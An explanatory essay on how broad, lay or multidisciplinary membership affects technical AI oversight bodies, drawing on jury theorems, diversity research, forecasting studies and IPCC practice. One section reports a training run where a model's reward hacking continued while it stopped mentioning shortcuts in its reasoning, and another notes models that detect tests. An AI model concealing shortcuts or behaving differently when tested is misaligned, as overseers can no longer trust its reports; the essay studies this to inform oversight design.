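# Does Broad Lay and Multidisciplinary Membership Strengthen or Weaken Technical AI Oversight?

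## What oversight bodies decide and who sits on them

An oversight body is an agency, board or committee that examines a technology or a trade on behalf of people outside it. Some only advise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and national bioethics commissions advise politicians on matters such as embryo research. Others have legal powers. A licensing board can bar a doctor from practice, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take a medical device off the market. Technical standards committees fall in between, since companies may ignore a standard until a law or a contract makes it binding. Governments and companies have recently added bodies to oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those in training to surpass them), and the membership of these bodies already varies a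 good deal.

The founders of an oversight body can appoint only specialists in the technology, or they can include people from other disciplines, regions, interest groups and the general public. That choice may affect how often the body gets technical questions right, how well it withstands industry pressure, and whether the public accepts its decisions. Researchers have very little experimental evidence on these effects. They mostly compare existing bodies, which differ in budget, powers and history as well as membership, and few of those bodies deal with AI.

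### Four tasks

Overseeing a new drug involves four jobs. The first is to establish the facts, such as how often the drug damages the liver and at what dose. The second is to decide how much damage is acceptable. A rate that patients would tolerate in a cancer drug may be far too high in a headache pill. The third is to write a rule, perhaps a maximum dose or a warning label, in words that a manufacturer can follow and a court can apply. The fourth is to check compliance by inspecting factories and reading reports of side effects. A single agency may do all four, or a government may divide them among several.

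Oversight bodies face both factual questions and value questions. A factual question has a correct answer that evidence could establish, even if nobody has that evidence yet. A value question is about what risk or outcome is acceptable. Establishing facts and checking compliance raise mostly factual questions, while setting the acceptable level of risk is a value question. Writing rules involves both, because whoever writes a rule needs to know what will work and decide who should bear the burden.

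The classic treatment of this division is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study that the US Congress requested after disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. It uses "risk assessment" for the factual work of finding out whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the chemical people encounter, and how large and how uncertain the resulting risk is, and "risk management" for choosing what to do, based on economic, social and political concerns as well as the science.

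The committee thought that the factual part also involved policy. For example, scientists who have tested a chemical on animals at high doses need a mathematical model to estimate its effects on people at low doses, and the data may not determine which model to use. Choosing the more cautious model is then partly a policy decision, even though it is made within the scientific work. The committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in advance through written guidelines. It also wanted them to keep assessment and management conceptually distinct, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure.

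In 1996 another committee went further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, which argues that describing a risk at all involves value judgments and that citizens without technical expertise may have information the analysts need. For example, an exposure estimate may assume that factory workers wear masks, while a worker may know that nobody on the night shift does. If so, lay people can sometimes improve the answer to a factual question, but they do it through local knowledge of the hazard, which has little to do with being typical members of the public.

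### Four ways of widening membership

People who call for "broad" or "diverse" membership may have any of four changes in mind.

One way to broaden membership is to add disciplines. Members of a multidisciplinary body come from several professions or sciences, and each is an expert in something. The 1983 committee was of this type. The Council chose all 14 members for their special competence, and they included a cancer researcher, a law professor, a political scientist and specialists in decision-making.

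A second change is to draw members from more regions or demographic groups. This makes a body more representative, meaning that its members resemble the population it serves in region, sex, age, occupation or opinion. Their training may stay the same, as when an IPCC author team recruits more scientists from Africa and South America.

Founders can also seat stakeholder representatives, who speak for an organised interest such as consumers, workers or companies. They may know the subject very well, but their job is to advance a position. Experts and stakeholder representatives are not always easy to tell apart. The 1983 committee had one member from the health and safety department of the United Auto Workers union and another from the chemical company American Cyanamid. Both sat as experts but had inside knowledge of an interested party.

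Lay members are appointed without regard to professional expertise in the subject. On a regulator or licensing board, a lay member whose role is to speak for the public rather than the regulated trade is usually called a public member. A citizens' assembly consists entirely of residents chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The organisers usually also balance the group by age, sex and region, so an assembly combines lay membership with demographic representativeness, and it can be hard to tell which of the two produced a given result.

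Evidence for one of these changes does not carry over to the others. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist, counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Mittelsteadt also examined a task force that Congress had set up to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress had required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The plan's economic premise was that the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of the field, yet the task force's 104-page report had only two paragraphs on the shape of that problem and a great deal on how to build and run the resource. Mittelsteadt thinks the premise was probably wrong. A single report is thin evidence, but even if Mittelsteadt is right, the remedy is to appoint economists,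 because twelve people chosen by lot would have been no better placed to analyse the market for computing.

Membership also differs from consultation. Members see the documents, question witnesses and usually vote, whereas people whom a body consults have no say in whether it acts on what they write. US agencies must invite written comments on most proposed rules and consider what they receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Findings about open comment periods are therefore weak evidence about the effects of membership.

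### Technical competence

A body's technical competence is its ability to answer factual questions about the technology correctly. An evaluator could measure it by giving the body problems with known answers, comparing its forecasts with what later happened, or having a second panel repeat the body's work without seeing its conclusions. These methods take more work than counting members' doctorates, but they are much more informative.

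A training run that Google described in October 2026 illustrates why competence matters. AI developers train models partly by rewarding successful work, and a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that grades its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers read it for signs of cheating. In the run that Google described, the training process also had access to the written reasoning, and so put direct pressure on what the model wrote there.

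The figures looked reassuring at first. Over the course of training, language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. An overseer who saw only that number would have concluded that the model was cheating less. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the fuller passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and it points the other way. Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in step with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Google also looked at a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, and there the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison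 suggests that the pressure had taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. (The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 itself.)

To avoid the mistake, an overseer would have had to know that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour, and to ask for the other figures and the comparison run. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate question of values, and knowing how the training worked gives nobody special authority to answer it. People might accept a model that conceals more than a third of its shortcuts if it drafts advertisements, but refuse it if it checks the safety of other models.

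### Resistance to capture

Capture is a regulator's steady drift toward serving the industry it oversees. It does not always lead to lax rules. Carpenter and Moss, in their *Introduction* to the standard volume on the subject, report the charge that firms can use a captured regulator against competitors and to keep new ones out. A strict licensing scheme that only the largest companies can afford might be an example.

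The most familiar ways an industry captures its regulators involve money and careers. Bribery is the crude form. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a subtler form, in which regulators acquire skills specific to one industry and many of the best jobs later open to them are in that industry. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid making enemies there, even if no company offers anything.

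Dependence on industry information can affect even a regulator with no career interest in the industry. Companies know the most about their own products, so a regulator has to ask them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, the information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them. Companies might also overwhelm an agency with technical material that only they can interpret. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of a given length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming agencies through public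 comments alone. The result does not apply to private meetings or to test data that only the developer holds, and it reveals little about lay commenters, because the study set aside 10,452 short submissions, about 80% of them from individuals.

The remaining route is shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture and which doesn't require bad faith. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2013) applied the idea to US financial regulators before the 2008 crash, who seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation served the public. ProMarket reported that, in Kwak's account, regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as higher in status, and people in their social networks.

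All three routes are hard to measure. A decision that matches what the industry wanted does not prove capture, since the industry may have wanted a good rule. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that the influence of shared outlook is hard to measure, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes and data on friendships are scarce. Researchers can more easily count job moves, trace where a body's evidence came from, or compare the decisions of otherwise similar boards with different members.

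New members also affect the routes differently. A lay member normally has no industry career to protect and no graduate school ties to its engineers, but may depend more than a specialist on what the company chooses to explain. Adding an independent engineer reduces that dependence, but may bring in someone who shares the industry's outlook and is attracted by its salaries.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a body's right to decide, which is a question for political philosophy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), for example, requires a body to justify its decisions with reasons that are accessible to the people bound by those decisions and that reasonable people could accept. Legitimacy can also mean people's belief that the body has that right, which surveys can measure. Because almost anyone will accept a decision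 they like, the most telling surveys ask whether people would accept one they dislike.

Either kind of legitimacy may come from who takes part, from fair procedure or from good results. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. A panel of specialists that publishes its reasoning and excludes members with conflicts of interest could do well on procedure and results but poorly on participation. A citizens' assembly whose report the government shelves does well on participation but poorly on results. Changing a body's membership directly changes only who takes part. It can affect procedure or results only indirectly, for instance when a lay member insists on an explanation in plain language.

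*Understanding Risk* seeks decisions that are both better and more widely accepted, though a body could achieve one without the other. It also warns that wrongly limiting participation can reduce trust in a body, but acknowledges that many of its own examples had never been carefully evaluated and that no clear definitions of success were available.

### Specialists or a broader membership

The case for specialists starts from the premise, stated by Rost, that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee. Frontier AI already makes this difficult, because some models can detect a test and behave differently during it, and even full access to a model's internals does not solve the problem. On this argument, if experts struggle, people without training will do worse. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025), which sets out both sides, adds the philosopher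 of science Étienne Klein's objection that evidence and method establish scientific truth, and that a vote cannot. It also lists the concerns that deliberation takes months while the field changes faster, and that public debate exaggerates both the dangers and the benefits of AI. In 1996 the National Academies took seriously a related worry that bringing affected parties into technical discussions might cause delay and confusion. Lay members may also end up following whoever explains things most smoothly, and that person may well work for the company.

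Supporters of broader membership reply that specialists are not independent of one another. They attended the same departments, rely on the same tests and read the same papers, and many have worked for AI developers or may want to. They are therefore liable to shared error, meaning mistakes that members make together because they have the same training, data or interests. Adding a tenth specialist with the same blind spot will not correct the other nine. Formal models of group accuracy address how much a less skilled but more independent member would help. Supporters also argue that technical knowledge gives specialists no right to decide value questions for everyone else.

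In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) observes that human overseers can fail because they lack competence or have harmful incentives. Advocates of specialist bodies worry mainly about incompetence, while advocates of broad membership worry mainly about incentives, which is partly why they don't address each other's arguments. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that both failures will occur, with duties to give reasons, limited terms of office and collective decisions.

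A natural compromise would give factual questions to the specialists and value questions to everyone. This works best when the two kinds of question can be separated cleanly, but the choice of a dose model in chemical regulation suggests that they sometimes cannot. The same difficulty arises with AI. Someone at Google had to decide which kinds of behaviour qualified as shortcuts before anyone there could count them.

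## How adding members changes a group's accuracy

Supporters of broad membership argue that specialists make the same mistakes as each other, while opponents argue that lay people make more mistakes. Both can be right, so a new member's effect on the group's accuracy depends on how skilled they are, how much their mistakes overlap with other members', and how the group combines its members' views. Simple models show how these factors trade off, but only for questions that have a correct answer.

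### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet analysed a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members err independently, so one member's error gives no clue about whether the others are wrong. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the group less accurate. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021), theorems of this kind now form the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make correct decisions.

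A hypothetical panel of five experts votes on whether a new AI model can break into a certain kind of computer network. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right in 32.77% of cases, exactly four in 40.96% and exactly three in 20.48%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time, compared with 80% for a single expert.

If four lay members who are each right 55% of the time join the five experts, and all nine people have equal votes, the group's accuracy falls to 89.6%. Three experts voting alone would also be right about that often, so adding the four lay members lowers accuracy about as much as removing two experts.

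Adding the lay members lowers the group's accuracy, even though each is right more than half the time. Their votes matter only when they overturn the experts' majority, which is usually right. In 10,000 decisions they would overturn 663 correct expert majorities and 206 wrong ones. In most of the 663, the experts split three to two in favour of the right answer and at least three of the four lay members side with the minority.

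The result is sensitive to the lay members' skill. If they were right about 66% of the time, the nine-member panel would match the five experts, and above that level it would beat them. How much lay members learn while they serve therefore matters a good deal, and studies of citizens' assemblies have examined this. Adding members can also make up for lower skill, but it takes many of them. An all-lay panel whose members were each right 55% of the time would need about 245 people, all erring independently, to match the five experts.

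In forecasting tournaments, adding weaker members made a team less accurate, although the members were AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of these programs with ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal performance. The team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, practically a tie. The team of all 274 did worse, scoring −12.08.

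### Weighting the votes

Equal votes cause the problem here because they ignore the difference in skill. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely initially and that each member is equally accurate whichever is true. An expert who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote yes when the answer is yes as when it is no (0.8 divided by 0.2). An expert's yes vote should therefore multiply the odds on yes by 4, while a yes vote from a lay member who is right 55% of the time should multiply them by only about 1.22 (0.55 divided by 0.45).

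When members err independently, these multipliers combine by multiplication. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of

log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the member's chance of being right. The group then picks the side with the larger total. No other way of combining the votes is right more often. A member at exactly 50% gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the best use of that person's vote is to count it for the other side.

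With natural logarithms, each expert has a weight of 1.39 and each lay member 0.20. The closest split among the experts is three to two, which leaves a margin of 1.39. Four lay members voting together have a combined weight of 0.80, so they cannot change the result, and accuracy returns to 94.2%. It would take seven lay members voting together to overcome a margin of one expert.

The formula therefore protects the panel's accuracy by giving the lay votes no influence on the result. A government that appointed four members of the public to reassure people might find this hard to explain. The formula also requires the panel to know how accurate each member is, and few oversight bodies have ever tested their members on problems with known answers.

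### When experts are wrong together

Real experts do not err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and argue that assuming it leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They use premises they consider more defensible to prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups.

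Suppose all five experts are wrong together in 15% of cases, perhaps because they all rely on a safety test that the AI model has learned to recognise. If their average accuracy is still 80%, each expert must be right about 94% of the time in the remaining 85% of cases, where they err independently. A majority of them is almost always right in those cases, so the panel is right 84.8% of the time overall, more than nine percentage points less often than without the shared error.

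Adding the four lay members does not solve the problem. The mixed panel is right 83.5% of the time, and even perfect lay members could not raise that above 85%, because four votes cannot beat five when all the experts are wrong. Weighting votes by average skill does not help either, because it gives less weight to the lay members, who might have noticed the experts' mistake. With six lay members, the experts would lose their majority, but all six lay members would have to be right at once to outvote them. If each is right 55% of the time, that happens less than 3% of the time.

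Experts from other fields could improve accuracy more. Suppose the founders replace three of the five experts with such specialists, who are also right 80% of the time but do not share the blind spot and err independently. The panel's accuracy rises to 91.0%, because when the two remaining experts are misled, the other three can outvote them.

| Panel | All members err independently | Original experts share an error in 15% of cases |
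|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Five experts and four lay members, equal votes | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Five experts and four lay members, weighted votes | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Two of the experts and three specialists from other fields | 94.2% | 91.0% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in their survey *Jury Theorems* that assuming voters are independent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are competent. The example partly shows why. When all the cases are considered together, the experts are competent but their errors are linked, which violates Condorcet's independence assumption. Separating the misleading cases from the rest removes the link, but the experts are incompetent in the misleading cases, so the competence assumption fails there.

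### Objections and false alarms

A lay member who cannot win the vote can still give the panel a reason to re-examine a decision. Suppose the five experts decide 1,000 cases and are all wrong in 150 of them. The lay members raise a serious objection in 30% of those 150 cases and in 10% of the other 850. Each objection goes to a reviewer whose training differs from the experts'. The reviewer examines 45 shared mistakes and 85 other decisions, nearly all of them correct. If the reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, the panel gains 36 right answers and loses about 4. Its accuracy rises from 84.8% to about 88%, which is higher than four lay members could achieve by voting.

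These rates are invented, but the calculation shows what the benefit depends on. About two-thirds of the reviews are false alarms, and each false alarm costs money and delays a product that was probably fine. The panel carries out 130 reviews for a net gain of about 32 right answers, or roughly four reviews per additional right answer. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision could cause a disaster, but not if it would cause only a minor inconvenience.

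False alarms matter more when shared mistakes are rare. If 1,000 cases included 15 shared mistakes instead of 150, and everything else stayed the same, the reviewer would correct fewer than four mistakes and wrongly overturn about five sound decisions. The objections would then make the panel less accurate, even ignoring the cost of the reviews.

Lay members also have to object more often to bad decisions than to good ones. If they object to 10% of each, the panel would do just as well picking cases for review at random. The reviewer must also not share the experts' blind spot, because a reviewer who does will confirm the mistake.

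In this example, outsiders improve accuracy by raising objections that somebody examines, but their votes do not improve it. Five confident experts can easily vote down a request to look again unless the rules let lay members require a review.

### Can diversity beat ability?

The jury theorem treats members as voters, but members also solve problems by building on one another's ideas. Lu Hong and Scott Page studied this process in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) and reached a conclusion much more favourable to broad membership.

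In Hong and Page's simulations, a team searches thousands of possible solutions for the best one. Each solver has a heuristic, which is a short list of places to look next. A solver who finds a better solution in one of those places moves to it, and otherwise gets stuck. A teammate with a different heuristic may then be able to continue. Teams of randomly chosen solvers did better than teams of the solvers who scored best individually, because the best solvers tended to have similar heuristics and so to get stuck in the same places.

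They also proved a theorem, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it. There are four possible solutions, A to D, and D is the best. The table shows the solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
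|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75, while Solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.69. A team of several copies of Solver 1 still averages 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at B. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so two weaker solvers do better than any number of copies of the best one. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D.

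The general theorem works similarly. Romaniega counts ten assumptions behind it. It assumes that all solvers value the solutions identically and that exactly one solution is best. It also assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that none can reach the best solution from every starting point, and that for every solution except the best, some solver can improve on it. Finally, it assumes a single best solver and an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, so a team of the best solvers consists entirely of copies of one solver. A large enough random team contains every kind of solver, so some member can always improve on the current solution, and the team always reaches the best one.

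The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to an argument for democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013) and later work. Landemore argues that a group most needs cognitive diversity, a variety of ways of seeing and approaching a problem, and that including more people is a good way to get it. On this view, a large, inclusive group can be expected to make better decisions than a small group of the most able people. If this is right, lay members improve a body's technical competence as well as its legitimacy.

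In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that the theorem needed an assumption Hong and Page had not stated: that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that without the mathematics, the theorem's content is very simple. She also objected that the simulations showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

Romaniega agrees that the theorem is simple and adds that its assumptions lead almost directly to its conclusion. Without some of the technical assumptions, such as a single best solver, diversity is no longer guaranteed to beat ability. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in a similar framework without the copies, in which ability beats diversity. Romaniega argues that the original theorem needs a solver who is more able exactly where the others fail, and that calling this "diversity" is misleading. Romaniega also argues that Landemore misstates the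 theorem and applies it to politics, where its assumptions don't hold, but still considers diversity one important factor among others.

Defenders have responded mainly to criticism of the simulations. Daniel Kuehn (2017) and Daniel Singer (2019) answered the objection about randomness, and Singer proposed measuring a team's diversity by how much of the full range of heuristics it covers. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf considers those answers adequate, while Romaniega thinks they don't address the problems with the theorem.

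Bennett Holman, Patrick Grim and colleagues made a separate, more constructive criticism. They showed that the "experts" in Hong and Page's simulations are not experts in the ordinary sense, because solvers who do well on one problem do not then do well on others. In simulations where experts succeed repeatedly, diverse groups still outperformed expert groups in some circumstances, mainly when the solvers had a wide range of ideas to draw on.

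So a diverse group can outperform a group of more able members, but nobody has shown that it usually does. The model assumes that no solver ever makes things worse, which is especially doubtful for an oversight body because a persuasive member can talk colleagues out of a correct answer. It also assumes that all solvers value solutions identically, which members who disagree about acceptable risk do not. The model fits better when an outsider knows something specific that the experts don't. For example, a worker who reports that nobody on the night shift wears a mask is like Solver 2, who can take the step from B that Solver 1 cannot.

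### Small panels with yes-or-no questions

Oversight panels often choose between two options, such as approving or rejecting a drug. Hong and Page did not intend their model for such choices, and John Weymark proved in 2015 that it does not apply to them. Duijf's model does, and it is probably the closest formal analogue of an oversight panel.

In Duijf's model, each person consults five sources of evidence, which may be facts, arguments or personal experiences, and adopts the answer that most of them point to. Each source has some probability of pointing to the right answer, and the sources err independently, but two people who consult the same sources will make the same mistakes. Duijf then compared two kinds of nine-member team. The expert team consisted of the nine people with the highest individual accuracy, while diverse teams consisted of people whose sources overlapped as little as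 possible.

Two small examples from Duijf show why either a team of experts or a diverse team can be more accurate. In both, each team has three people, who each consult three of 18 sources. In the first example, four sources are right 90% of the time and the rest 50%. The experts use the four good sources, and if they pool their evidence and settle ties by tossing a coin, they are right about 97% of the time. A diverse team that happens to use none of the good sources is right 50% of the time. In the second example, the four best sources are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%. The experts still use only the best four and are right about 65% of the time, while a diverse team with nine sources is right about 71% of the time.

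Duijf's main simulations used 13 or 17 sources, with reliabilities spread evenly across a 20-point band whose midpoint varied from 55% to 75%. The expert team outperformed diverse teams when the average source was right 55% or 60% of the time. Diverse teams did better at 70% and 75%, and results at 65% were mixed. Broadly, expertise mattered more when the problem was hard or some sources were misleading, and diversity mattered more when the evidence was good and everyone was already fairly competent.

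The way the team deliberated did not change the winner, except when there were 17 sources with an average reliability of 65%. Duijf had expected it to make a difference. In one of the three versions, members stated only their opinions and voted. In another, they shared all their evidence and counted each piece once. In the third, they shared their evidence but gave extra weight to anything that several people mentioned, as real groups tend to do.

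When its members voted on their opinions, the nine-member expert team was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. The experts consulted so many of the same sources that any two disagreed in at most a quarter of cases. The expert team was still more accurate than a diverse team whenever its average member was more than about eight points more accurate than the diverse team's average member. In the worked example above, the gap between an expert and a lay member is 25 points.

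Duijf applies these results to small citizens' assemblies. Research on voters suggests that their average accuracy on political questions is below 80% and probably below 70%, which matches the settings where experts do better. Duijf concludes that anyone choosing such an assembly purely for accuracy should put expertise ahead of diversity.

That conclusion depends on a model that leaves out two things. The estimate of voters' accuracy describes people who have had no briefing, whereas assembly members spend days questioning witnesses. The model also assumes that sources err independently, so nothing can corrupt the best ones all at once. But an AI company that supplies most of the evidence about its own system could corrupt them together, misleading every expert who consulted them. Someone who had listened to a former employee or an unhappy customer would then contribute more than the model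 predicts.

### What happens in real groups

Measured effects of diversity on team performance are small. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. Differences in demographics, job background and thinking each had a positive average correlation with performance, but all were below 0.1, which means each kind of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks.

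An average near zero is what we would expect from the models if diversity helps some teams and hurts others. It gives little support to the claim that diverse groups are generally much better or much worse. It is also weak evidence about lay members, since most of these teams consisted of employees or students who had roughly the training their task required.

Groups may get so little from their diversity partly because they fail to use it. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student got only some of the best candidate's good points, though the group had all the information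 between them. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate. The students mostly talked about what they all already knew.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a panel of nine has a 96% chance of hearing a fact that everybody knows, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. People also tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, so a fact that comes up once may make little impression.

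Later experiments confirmed the pattern. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when each member had only part of the crucial information than when every member had all of it.

Groups tend to neglect knowledge or doubts that only one member has. This weakens the argument that outsiders help by raising objections, because those are the contributions that make a lay member valuable. A lone lay member among specialists may also hesitate to speak up, so appointing one is not enough to ensure that their objections are considered. The experiments used small groups of strangers, often students, who had about an hour to decide, and a well-chaired committee that meets for months could do better.

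### Who foresaw the pace of AI progress

Few studies compare lay and expert accuracy on questions about AI. The best recent evidence comes from forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

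Some of the misses were large. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

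That is a large shared error, and adding disciplines might not have prevented it. Several of the forecasts that Todd scored come from a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their profession did not predict their views. A panel that wanted a range of views on the speed of AI progress would have had to ask candidates what they thought.

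Members of the public would have pulled such a panel further from the truth. In the same survey, their median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and for more in 21%. They were also slow to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040, made on a ten-point scale before and after nine months of rapid progress. Superforecasters raised their estimates by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

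An earlier tournament, in 2022, had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, educated members of the public were far less accurate than the typical participant, scoring at about the third percentile. That score covers 38 questions, on climate technology and weapons as well as AI.

On the AI benchmarks in that tournament, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. On climate technology, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real figure was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts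 more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

The same doubt applies to the success of company leaders in Todd's comparison. They had private knowledge of their own research, but the need to raise money also gave them a reason to be optimistic, and habitual optimism looks like insight when progress is unexpectedly fast. The questions were also closely related, so one surprise about the speed of AI progress could make a group wrong on most of them. Todd's results are therefore closer to a single observation than to dozens of independent ones.

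These forecasts show that people who answer a survey without special preparation are worse than experts at predicting the pace of AI, which is a good reason not to let untrained members settle such questions by vote. But members of an oversight body might receive briefings, question witnesses and read a company's documents, and the survey respondents did none of these. The surveys also did not test whether lay people can spot a gap in an expert's argument, and they have no bearing on what level of risk is acceptable.

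Long experience in the field may not be necessary for good forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed forecasts from 421 volunteers, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Most had a professional or academic background in AI, but usually no more than five years' worth. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on most of the other technical tests, but they expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The volunteers followed AI closely and chose to take part, so they are a poor guide to how well residents chosen by lot would forecast. Their results do suggest that an oversight body could find useful forecasters well outside the senior ranks of the profession if it tested candidates on their predictions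 before appointing them.

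## Selecting experts for balance: IPCC authorship

The IPCC, often named as a model for the UN's scientific panel on AI, has been broadening its authorship for more than 30 years. In 1990 about 90% of its authors were men, and about 90% worked in the global north (mainly Europe, North America and a few other rich countries). In the seventh assessment, now under way, nearly half are women and half are citizens of the global south. All of them are still experts on some aspect of climate change, so the IPCC's experience is evidence about balance among experts but not about lay membership.

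### How the IPCC chooses an author

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Once governments have agreed on the outlines of the three groups' reports, the IPCC asks them and its observer organisations to nominate authors. Observer organisations are international and non-governmental bodies that may attend IPCC meetings.

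Scientists usually apply through an office in the country where they work, often in the environment ministry or the weather service, and that office decides which names to send on. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon for *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (2023) that some governments simply collect CVs, others make their own selection, and in a few countries applicants have to be "friendly" to the government. Scientists can also apply through observer organisations, as one African author did after getting no reply from the office at home.

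Next, the working group's support staff draft a list, and the bureau, a committee of elected scientists, revises and approves it. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the authors should reflect a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic expertise and views, different regions, a mixture of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and a balance of men and women. Only the regional criterion includes a number, which is at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. The bureau has to report on how far it met these aims. This check led Working Group I to reconsider its list during selection for the fifth assessment, because it had too few authors from developing countries.

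Two coordinating lead authors usually run each chapter, and a team of six to 16 lead authors writes it. Review editors make sure that the authors respond to reviewers' comments. The IPCC does not pay the authors or the review editors.

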